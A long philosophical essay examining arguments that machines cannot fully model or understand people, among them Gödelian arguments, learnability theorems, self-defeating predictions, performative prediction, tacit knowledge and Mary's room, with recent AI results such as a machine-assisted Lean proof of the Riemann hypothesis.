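1. A machine has a fixed stock of initial assumptions and operations, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
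3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind, whichever machine it was.

Lucas describes this as a game. His opponent specifies a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The opponent may also build in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. That routine is still a finite rule, so the whole machine corresponds to a formal system with its own Gödel sentence. In Lucas's view, adding a random element doesn't help either, because a machine that picks its theorems at random is not a model of intelligence.

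Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument would, if it works, refute both the theory that the human mind is a computer and the view that a machine could in principle have all human cognitive abilities.

Lucas's argument matters less to the question of whether machines can understand people. He allows that engineers may one day build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour. He denies only that a single machine could simulate every piece, and he concedes that the question it would fail on is niggling and even trivial. If he is right, no program can fully model Ruth, because it would miss at least one very long statement about whole numbers that she could in principle see to be true. The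 program might still be right about Bristol, her mother and everything else she cares about.

### Knowing that one is consistent

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, H is true. The machine can prove this too. Writing Con(Z) for a formula that expresses the consistency of a system Z, Benacerraf explains that

Con(Z) → H

is itself a theorem of Z. If Z could also prove Con(Z), it would have a proof of H, which is impossible for a consistent system. So a consistent Z cannot prove Con(Z), and this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Lucas is ahead of the machine only if he knows that the machine is consistent. He admits that "there is no absolute proof of this" and that an inconsistency may always have escaped notice.

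Lucas thinks we may nevertheless assume that people are consistent, because we treat our contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them when someone points them out. That fairly describes what mathematicians aim at, but they can aim at consistency without knowing that they have achieved it. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed in the system he published in 1893 until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

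*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of a conscious computer, restates Lucas's argument using Gödel's second theorem. In this version, insightful people can intuit the consistency of many systems that cannot prove it themselves. This is plausible for Peano arithmetic, whose axioms fit on half a page. But Lucas would need to intuit the consistency of whatever system captures all the mathematics he could ever produce. Written as a program, that system might run to billions of lines, and it is hard to see how anyone could intuit that it never contradicts itself.

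Benacerraf also argues that Lucas equivocates on "prove". The machine cannot prove H from its own axioms by its own rules, but neither can Lucas. He may be able to argue informally that H is true, but Gödel's theorem does not obviously stop a machine from doing the same. Lucas could reply that the formal system was meant to cover everything the machine can produce as true, by any means. But then it would also cover the machine's guesses and bad arguments, which makes its consistency even less evident.

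Suppose Lucas is a machine. To win the game against himself, he would have to find out which program he runs on and prove that it is his. Benacerraf's best-known point is that he may be unable to do this. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, puts it this way: for every program *e*, if a suitably idealised version of me is *e*, then I cannot prove with mathematical certainty that I am *e*, though I may have very good inductive evidence that I am. Shapiro adds that Gödel made essentially this point in his 1951 Gibbs lecture. Gödel concluded there that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He preferred the first possibility but did not claim that his theorem established it.

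This leaves a narrow limit on self-knowledge. If a neuroscientist gave Ruth a print-out of her program and excellent evidence that it was hers, the theorem would only stop her from *proving* that it was. It would not stop the neuroscientist from using the print-out to predict her.

Even the limit on self-knowledge depends on an assumption. Logicians had shown that an idealised machine capable of logic, arithmetic and self-reflection cannot know its own program. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, observes that the proofs always assume that the machine also knows its own reliability, meaning it knows that whatever it knows is true. He drops that assumption and constructs a machine that does know its own program. An idealised machine of this kind can know its own program or its own reliability, but not both, and people seem to know little about either.

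*Provability of Consistency*, a 2026 preprint, offers another objection to the argument, though the case against Lucas doesn't depend on it. It argues that Con(Z) demands more than consistency requires, and that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to what the mathematician David Hilbert wanted, using a procedure that deals with the system's actual derivations. If this is right, machines don't have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose attribute to them. But Gödel's theorem still holds and Con(Z) remains unprovable in Z, so a supporter of Lucas could deny that he meant the weaker property by consistency.

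The logician Martin Davis rejected Penrose's version in two short papers. He was a mechanist, convinced that human brains cannot get around incompleteness, but he didn't claim that Gödel had proved it. *Martin Davis* (2025) quotes his view that the theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion". This seems right, because the failure of Lucas's argument shows only that Gödel's theorem is compatible with people being machines, not that they are machines.

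### A machine and the Riemann hypothesis

The idea that Gödel's theorems limit AI persists. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an editorial published after a run of mathematical successes by AI, suggests that the incompleteness theorems may mark the point where those successes end. The editorial notes that language models are based on probability rather than logic, but replies that probability theory is itself a formal system. Lucas's argument, however, needs a system whose theorems are the statements that the model produces as true. Language models contradict themselves often enough that no such system could be consistent. Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system, because such a system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence.

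The most striking success is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where a certain function equals zero has real part ½. The conjecture matters because these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is about 17 million lines long.

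There is strong evidence that the proof is correct. A day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking the statement matters because a correct proof of an easier claim would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that all 175,187 modules pass and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof could be wrong only if several independent checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars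 for a proof, had still not decided in December whether to pay, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Its president said that the prize rules predate AI.

None of this bears on Lucas's argument. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable from Lean's axioms, and so within one fixed formal system, while Gödel's theorem concerns sentences that such a system cannot prove. Lucas had also conceded in 1961 that machines would surpass human minds in nearly all respects, so a machine that surpasses them here does not contradict him.

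The proof does count against a looser idea that often accompanies the argument, that machines follow rules and so lack the insight that hard mathematics requires. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* places the hypothesis among hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has solved since September. The publication Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, so this ability may not extend to matters like Ruth's job offer.

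The checking of the proof also shows how people come to trust a formal system. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean's axioms alone cannot provide a complete guarantee of that kind if they are consistent, so it must rest on some further assumption. Mathematicians accept such assumptions because they seem natural and long use has turned up no contradiction. This is good evidence, but weighing it takes no special power to see consistency, and nothing prevents a machine from doing the same. For now, people are the ones who lack understanding. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, noted that no human being yet fully understands the proof.

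### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking may well be a form of computation. But they say that creating a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour would take far too long.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, *n*. With *n* = 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes almost at once. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

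The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and who can collect error-free examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some set length, such that

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may be tiny and may shrink as descriptions get longer, though no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. This is a very weak requirement. If there are two possible answers to the hospital and only one would be human-like, guessing succeeds half of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has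 to do slightly better. She can even fail in many of her attempts to find the program.

The theorem is that no tractable method accomplishes this. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a certain puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. The solver draws examples from an unknown source, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to find out which.
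2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run her method on the source.
3. If a short program predicts every label, her method returns one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, her method cannot return one that does. A test on fresh examples tells her which case she is in.
4. So her method would solve the puzzle quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that this is impossible, even for algorithms that may toss coins.
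5. So she has no such method.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the coming decades will be decoys, which resemble human minds in some respects but are otherwise nothing like them. If the theorem held for real human behaviour, it would also apply to self-programming systems, because Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one that rewrites itself. The limit would be practical, because it concerns computing time, but it would also be permanent.

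The second step is the weak point. Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. Hirahara's puzzle is hard because the examples can come from any source, including one designed to hide its pattern. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour. That method might fail on Hirahara's sources, in which case it wouldn't solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction.

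This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Only the names of the sets make the formal problem about humans. If one replaces situations with pictures of handwritten digits, and behaviours with the names of the digits, the same steps would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to read digits. Neural networks have done that very accurately for decades. They can do it because pictures of digits are a special, very regular kind of data.

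Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Somebody would first have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst sources. The proof would also have to account for a learning system's inductive biases, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. A system whose biases suit the data can learn quickly what an unbiased one would never find. Van Rooij and her colleagues might say that human behaviour is too open-ended for any bias to suit it. That could be true, but the theorem was supposed to establish it. They would then need evidence that people lack learnable patterns, much as Landgrebe and Smith did.

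Language models are also awkward for the theorem, because they give human-like replies to a vast range of remarks far more often than chance would predict. They don't strictly refute it, since a theorem about how computing time grows is compatible with success at every length of conversation anyone has tried. Children are awkward for it too, because they learn to behave like human beings within a few years, from much less data than Dr Ingenia has. Evolution gives them a head start, but an engineer might also give a machine one.

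### The person who does the opposite

Suppose the hospital's computer shows Ruth a prediction that she will turn the job down. She is annoyed and accepts. If it had shown her the opposite prediction, she would have declined. No prediction it can show her will come true, however much information it has.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, made a more subtle argument of this kind in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Imagine that Ruth's brain is entirely deterministic and that an observer has calculated what it will do. If Ruth came to believe the result, her brain would no longer be in the state the observer used in his calculation, so the result might no longer hold. Ruth would therefore not be right to accept any description of her choice as inevitable whether or not she believed it. MacKay did not deny that a silent observer could be right every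 time, but he claimed that Ruth would not be mistaken to reject the observer's prediction, even though it was correct for the observer.

Defiance of this sort requires no free will and hardly any intelligence. Here is a complete program for a lamp, where 1 means on and 0 means off:

read the prediction *p*; set the lamp to 1 − *p*

The program turns the lamp off if someone predicts that it will be on, and on if someone predicts that it will be off. Every prediction the program receives turns out false, yet anyone who has read the program knows what the lamp will do in each case. Likewise, a full model of Ruth would be correct even though any prediction announced to her would be false, because the model would include the fact that she accepts when she hears "decline" and declines when she hears "accept".

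The hospital could also put its prediction in a sealed envelope. Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that keeping a prediction secret doesn't guarantee it will come true. He reasoned that someone determined to avoid prediction could in principle have the same data, laws and calculations as the predictor, so she could work out what is in the envelope and do the opposite.

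David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the mistake the following year, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). Both parties need enough time to finish their calculations, and the time that each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. The predictor has to take account of Ruth's thinking, which includes her reconstruction of his prediction. To complete that reconstruction, Ruth has to follow all of his work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them needs at least ten minutes more than the other spends. If P and R are the minutes that the predictor and Ruth spend, both succeed only if

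P ≥ R + 10 and R ≥ P + 10

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. For any given Ruth there could be a predictor with enough time to predict her, and for any given predictor a Ruth with enough time to escape him, but it doesn't follow that one Ruth could escape every predictor. Because computers calculate much faster than people, she seems unable to escape the prediction in the sealed envelope.

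### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, as when an opinion poll leads some voters to back the favourite and others to rally to the underdog. Two papers from 1954 showed that an accurate public forecast can still be possible. They were *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of AI, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani.

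Suppose that when a newspaper publishes the forecast that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, her actual share is

f(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.3*p*

This is an underdog effect, as a better forecast costs her votes. If the newspaper publishes 0.60, she gets 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42, and the forecast is badly wrong. But the newspaper can look for a forecast that its own publication makes true, which is a solution of

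*p* = 0.6 − 0.3*p*

so 1.3*p* = 0.6 and *p* ≈ 0.46. If the newspaper publishes 0.46, the underdog effect takes her to 0.6 − 0.138 ≈ 0.46. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f.

A fixed point must exist in this example and whenever f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and both forecast and result lie between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0 the actual share cannot be below the forecast, and at *p* = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal at some *p* from 0 to 1. Simon used a more general theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

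A fixed point guarantees only that an accurate public forecast exists. To find it, the newspaper has to know how voters react, and a strong bandwagon effect can produce several accurate forecasts. Suppose the candidate gets 40 percent whenever the forecast is below 45, gets 60 percent whenever it is above 55, and moves steadily from one to the other in between. Then a forecast of 40, 50 or 60 would come true if published, and the newspaper would be choosing the winner when it chose which one to print.

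A lone contrarian may leave no fixed point. Suppose Ruth hears the probability *p* that she will accept the job, and she accepts if *p* is below ½ and declines otherwise. No forecast can be correct, because her probability of accepting jumps from 1 to 0 at ½. If the computer announces 0.49, she is certain to accept, and if it announces 0.5, she is certain to decline. A person whose reaction varied gradually would be easier to deal with. If she accepted with probability 1 − *p*, the forecast 0.5 would be exactly right, although it would not help the hospital.

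The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate reacts continuously. For a large electorate this hardly matters. If ten thousand contrarians each switch abruptly at a different value of *p*, they produce a curve with ten thousand tiny steps, and some forecast is right to within one vote. Contrariness is therefore a more serious problem when a forecast is announced to one person than when it is announced to a crowd.

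Machine learning researchers have since taken up the subject under the name of performative prediction, from a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. They study models whose predictions change the data they are supposed to predict. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default, even if she never sees the rating. People can't defy a prediction they haven't seen, but it can still change the outcome if somebody acts on it.

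In practice, companies deal with this by retraining their models on new data every so often. In the election example, a newspaper that always published the previous result as its next forecast would print 0.60, 0.42, 0.474, 0.458 and so on, and each error would be 0.3 times the size of the one before. Perdomo and his colleagues prove a general version. Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

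ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the penalty for errors. For the newspaper, with squared error as the penalty, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.3, so the condition holds. If voters reacted more strongly, with f(*p*) = 1 − *p*, then ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. The forecasts would alternate between 0.60 and 0.40 forever, although 0.50 would have come true all along.

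Perdomo and his colleagues also distinguish a stable model, which is the best model for the data it brings about, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error after accounting for its influence on the data. In the election, 0.46 is stable. But suppose the newspaper's score is the average squared difference between *p* and each individual vote, which counts as 1 for the candidate and 0 against. The best forecast to publish is then about 0.469, which is slightly false, because her actual share will be 0.459. Publishing it pushes the result a little further from an even split, and individual votes are easier to predict when the result is lopsided. The gain is tiny here, but a company with more influence over people than a newspaper could improve its score considerably by making them more predictable.

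## Is there knowledge in people that no data can carry to a machine?

The newspaper in the election example can correct its forecasts because officials count every vote, but Denning thinks much of what matters about people never becomes data. He lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he says machine learning doesn't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and one's surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and social and historical culture. Ruth's work as a radiographer draws on most of them. She knows without thinking that a man with a broken wrist will need help with his coat. She notices when a patient is more frightened than he admits. She can turn a shoulder to the right angle for an X-ray but couldn't write down how.

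Denning's argument, as *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can process only data and instructions that have a physical encoding.
2. People cannot put tacit knowledge into words or any other symbols.
3. So nobody can encode tacit knowledge.
4. So no computer can acquire it.

Denning calls this the representation problem. He thinks it affects language models as much as older programs, because words only stand for meanings, which depend on tacit knowledge the text leaves out. He and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse put the point more cautiously in a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM. Since tacit knowledge cannot be recorded, they write, "it seems unlikely" that statistical inference from recorded data can reveal it.

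The second premise is plausible for much of what Ruth knows. But step 3 doesn't follow from it, because a skill she can't describe may still leave traces that an instrument can record. The classic writings on tacit knowledge contain several examples.

### What the cyclist cannot tell

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the fact that someone can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball, which he attends to, and subsidiary awareness of the bat, which he relies on. If he looks at the bat, he misses the ball. People often can't describe what they know only through subsidiary awareness. They recognise a friend at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. Teaching doesn't remove the difficulty, because a teacher's instructions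 work only if the pupil discovers for himself what the teacher could not say.

An observer may be able to record what a performer can't describe. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete. He also describes an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they couldn't feel it. The experimenters detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times. Another of his examples is the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice, Gold, from photographs but recognised him in a film of him walking. The film recorded whatever Fuchs recognised in the walk, even if he couldn't have said what it was.

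Denning could reply that a film records behaviour, not the knowledge behind it. He says that tacit knowledge is embodied and that we have no idea what to measure in our bodies to reveal it. That may well be true today. But if the knowledge is in the body, some physical state of the body holds it, and our not knowing which state to measure is a practical limit.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), used similar observations against the AI of his time, which followed explicit rules one step at a time. He pointed out that we may recognise a person's eyes only as part of the whole face, so no list of separate traits would let a program identify them. Members of a family can also look alike without sharing any single feature. He concluded that programmers could handle two of his four types of intelligent activity, and that the others must await "computers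 of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only prototype. This claim is weaker than Denning's because it allows that a machine built on other principles might succeed.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician and AI pioneer Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because he couldn't imagine how one would. That is a fair criticism of Dreyfus's general conclusion, but he was right that hand-written lists of traits would not work well for recognizing faces.

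### Twenty-five million facts

Denning's main evidence that much expert knowledge cannot be articulated as propositions is a project called Cyc. Expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have obtained from specialists, made mistakes that no specialist would make, and their designers blamed a lack of common sense. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to supply it by compiling a database of common-sense facts. After 40 years the database held 25 million entries, but by Denning's account it never made expert systems smart enough to be experts.

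Cyc may instead have failed because 25 million facts were too few, or because its ways of drawing conclusions from them were poor. Even if Denning is right, the project tested only one way of giving a machine common sense, which was to have people state it. Its failure is good evidence against relying on hand-written facts and rules, but little evidence about systems that learn from examples.

Writing everything down is hard partly because meaning depends on context. When Ruth says "Lovely", she means it if a patient has kept still, and means the opposite if the scanner has broken down. In the 1970s AI researchers tried to deal with this by describing stereotyped situations, such as a restaurant meal or a birthday party, and attaching the right expectations to each. But the program then had to identify which situation it was in, and that depended on a wider context that somebody also had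 to describe.

Denning thinks every assumption in a conversation rests on earlier conversations, which had contexts of their own, in a pattern he calls "endless and fractal". He includes culture in this inherited background, and by culture he means values, norms, histories and moods, among other things. He doubts that larger language models will ever acquire this background.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who has to write the background out. But understanding can't require all of it, because no person has traced all of it either. Ruth's colleague hears that "Lovely" is sarcastic without knowing anything about the history of sarcasm. A finite part of the background was enough for her, and she learned it mostly from examples. Denning would add that she learned it by living among people, in a body, and not by reading transcripts. That is a fair point, and it leaves open how much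 of the background a machine could learn from what people do record.

### Learning what nobody can state

The main reply to Denning is that a machine can learn a regularity that nobody has articulated. This rests on Kurt Fenstermacher's 2005 point that people's inability to explain what they know does not mean that nobody can represent it formally. Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* reproduces the abstract in which he made it.

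Image recognition is the clearest case. Nobody can write down the rule by which people tell a cat from a small dog, but engineers can train a neural network to do it with a large number of correctly labelled photographs. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses at each. The winning network of 2012 failed on 15.3 percent, while the runner-up, which relied on features that researchers had designed by hand, failed on 26.2 percent. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a researcher who had practised the task.

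Common sense is a harder test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". He chose them because answering seemed to require knowledge of the world that nobody bothers to state. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, reports that by 2019 several language models with extra training on such questions got more than 90 percent right. Kocijan and his colleagues don't think this showed common sense, since a model can sometimes answer correctly by exploiting accidental patterns in the wording.

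The result still weakens Denning's claim about text. Hardly anyone writes that a thing must be smaller than its container, but what people write about packing generally fits that rule. Unstated knowledge influences what people say, so a system that learns which sentences are likely may recover some of that knowledge.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that writing preserves only a trace of the writer's intentions, in the connections between symbols, and that only human readers can recover the meaning. But human readers see the same symbols and recover the meaning by drawing on a great deal of background, so the objection depends on how much of that background a machine can acquire.

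A machine can learn a task successfully without finding the regularity people use, as Denning and the computer scientist Ted Lewis point out in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019). A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a road-sign recogniser classify it as a speed limit sign, although no driver would be fooled. The network classified ordinary signs as people do but evidently relied on different clues. A model of Ruth could likewise match her judgments in familiar cases without using her reasons, and then go wrong when something unusual happens.

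### Robots that fold laundry

Bodily skill is harder to capture than picture recognition, because the internet has many photographs but few detailed records of how people move and what they feel as they move. Robot makers therefore create such records. A person steers a robot by remote control through a task, such as picking up a cup, while a computer stores the camera images and the person's commands. A network then learns to give the same commands in the same situations, without the person having to explain anything.

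Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain why imitation alone tends to fail. If the gripper drifts slightly away from the cup, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and its next movement may take it further off. Suppose a robot drifts off course only once in a thousand movements, on average, but never recovers. It completes a task of a thousand movements with probability

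0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it fails almost two times in three. One remedy is for a person to take over whenever the robot goes wrong, which adds examples of recovery to the training data.

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a system that learns from demonstrations, from corrections and from its own practice. A second network estimates how much each action helps to complete the task, and training favours the actions that help most. In the company's own tests, on some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The company also reported that the robot made espresso for 13 hours, and folded unfamiliar laundry for over two hours in a home it had not worked in before. The robot is clearly not an expert at these tasks. But few people could write down exactly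 how they fold a shirt, and the recordings evidently contained enough for the robot to learn to do it.

Progress of this kind is hard to make. Luo and colleagues note that every trial takes robot time and causes wear, that sensors can fail to record why an attempt failed, and that data robots collect on their own often bring modest gains, which level off and may even reverse. Robots have also learned to grasp objects through tens of thousands of their own attempts, guided only by the outcomes. This success in robotics doesn't help us understand people, because the robot may have found a way of grasping that no human uses. Similarly, a machine that could position a shoulder as well as Ruth does would not necessarily know how she does it.

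### Could the training data never exist?

Landgrebe and Smith maintain that machines can't acquire practical intelligence because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". They say this intelligence operates below the level of consciousness, dominates human behaviour and underlies the intellectual kind. They don't defend the claim about training data in their October 2026 paper, but mention it in connection with Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*.

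That essay starts from a list by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI, who had offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet on the arrival of AGI. Marcus listed tasks that he thought no AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, including driving reliably in an unfamiliar place without human help, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, and babysitting in a strange house. Smith adds others, such as settling a dispute, reading medical scans and managing a company, but drops Marcus's deadline and believes that AI will "forever" fail at these tasks.

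Smith's reason is the argument from complex systems again. He says that families and conversations follow no regular distribution, so no sample of their behaviour is representative. Ruth's regular habits count against this version as much as they did against the earlier one. Even if the argument worked, it would show that the data are unrepresentative, not that there are none.

Taken literally, the claim that practical knowledge leaves no usable data conflicts with one of Smith's examples. Smith observes that speaking a language is practical knowledge. English speakers use one sound for the "th" in "this" and another for the "th" in "thing", and few of them notice. Yet recordings of speech contain both sounds, and machines can learn from them. Smith accepts that AI has already succeeded at producing and interpreting language.

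Medical scans are another difficult example for Smith, who had said that AI had no success "of any sort" with tasks like reading them. Polanyi used trainee radiologists to illustrate knowledge that pupils acquire gradually from an expert, as they learn to see what he is talking about. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues published results from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 53,000 women in each group. Radiologists helped by an AI system found 338 cancers, against 262 in the group with standard screening, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial doesn't show that a machine can replace a radiologist, because radiologists still examined the scans, but the AI system clearly contributed to the result.

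There are still practical limits to the knowledge that data can carry to a machine, and some of them may last. Some practical intelligence shows mainly in rare events, such as when a babysitter has to deal with a fire, and nobody will stage thousands of house fires to collect data. A teenager can be a good babysitter without having seen a fire, so examples of fires can't be strictly necessary. But she has years of experience of houses, children and danger, and it isn't clear what would replace that in a machine. A column in Communications of the ACM adds that many people live in circumstances where they can't express themselves, so their knowledge never reaches the texts language models learn from.

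### What looked out of reach in 2019

In their 2019 article, Denning and Lewis ranked machines by their power to learn:

| Level | Kind of machine | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation that learns nothing new | A computer-controlled thermostat |
| 1 | Programs that apply written rules | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 2 | Systems that learn from labelled examples | Neural networks that recognise faces |
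| 3 | Systems that learn without a trainer | AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself |
| 4 | Many interacting agents | Teams of chess players and computers |
| 5 | Machines that are creative on their own | None |
| 6 | Machines that think, understand and are conscious | None |

They describe the ranking as scientifically quantifiable, arguing that lower-level machines cannot learn functions that higher-level machines can. But they offer no measurements or proof, and levels 2 and 3 seem to differ in how a machine learns rather than in what it can learn. For example, the same neural network could learn chess from expert games or from games against itself.

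The hierarchy leads them to the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable. Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove this, and that none has won general acceptance. Nobody had built a machine for the top two levels by 2019, but that does not prove the conclusion.

They thought that AlphaZero's method might not work in social systems, where a machine would have to infer the game by watching people play. In 2022 researchers at Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Cicero learned to negotiate partly from records of human games, and over 40 games in an online league it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. This weakens their doubt only partly, because Diplomacy has written rules and most of social life does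 not.

Level 5 is harder to judge, because it requires a machine to be creative "without the benefit of a team". Denning and Lewis mention genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate programs and keep the best, as an early attempt at machine creativity. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works similarly, but language models propose the changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method since 1969. People chose the problem and supplied the test of success. Whether any machine has reached level 5 therefore depends on how much human help one allows, but machines have clearly produced some new ideas.

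Denning and Lewis discuss Cyc and common sense under level 6, along with consciousness, compassion and sentience, but these topics may have little to do with one another. A machine might know everything about trophies and suitcases without feeling anything.

### What Mary learns when she sees red

Denning also makes two separate claims about a virtuoso violinist. She can't tell a pupil how she plays so beautifully, and a robot that imitated her would have no grasp of how she feels while playing. A robot might eventually learn to play from recordings of her bowing, but it is hard to see how it could learn from them what playing is like for her.

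Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of knowledge in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by sending out shrieks and detecting the echoes. We could learn exactly how a bat's brain handles the echoes and still not know what it is like to be the bat. Imagining that we hang upside down in an attic doesn't help, because we learn only what it would be like for *us* to behave as bats do. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how the mind could be physical, not that it is non-physical.

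Frank Jackson did draw that conclusion, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). His example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. The argument goes like this:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there was a fact that she didn't know.
4. So some facts are not physical.

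The essay *What do we mean by the word ‘Intelligence’?* applies the example to AI and argues that some aspects of reality "must be lived" and cannot be conveyed by description.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, not a fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Someone who had read every book about bicycles would also gain something on first riding one, but this wouldn't show that there are non-physical facts about bicycles. If they are right, step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, and knowing what an experience is like is a kind of know-how.

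Earl Conee challenged this reply with the case of a person who has no visual imagination and is looking at a red tomato. She surely knows what red is like while she is looking at it, even though she can't picture it. She may have gained one of the abilities, that of recognising red next time, but she seems to know what red is like before she exercises any of them. Jackson later abandoned his conclusion, though philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

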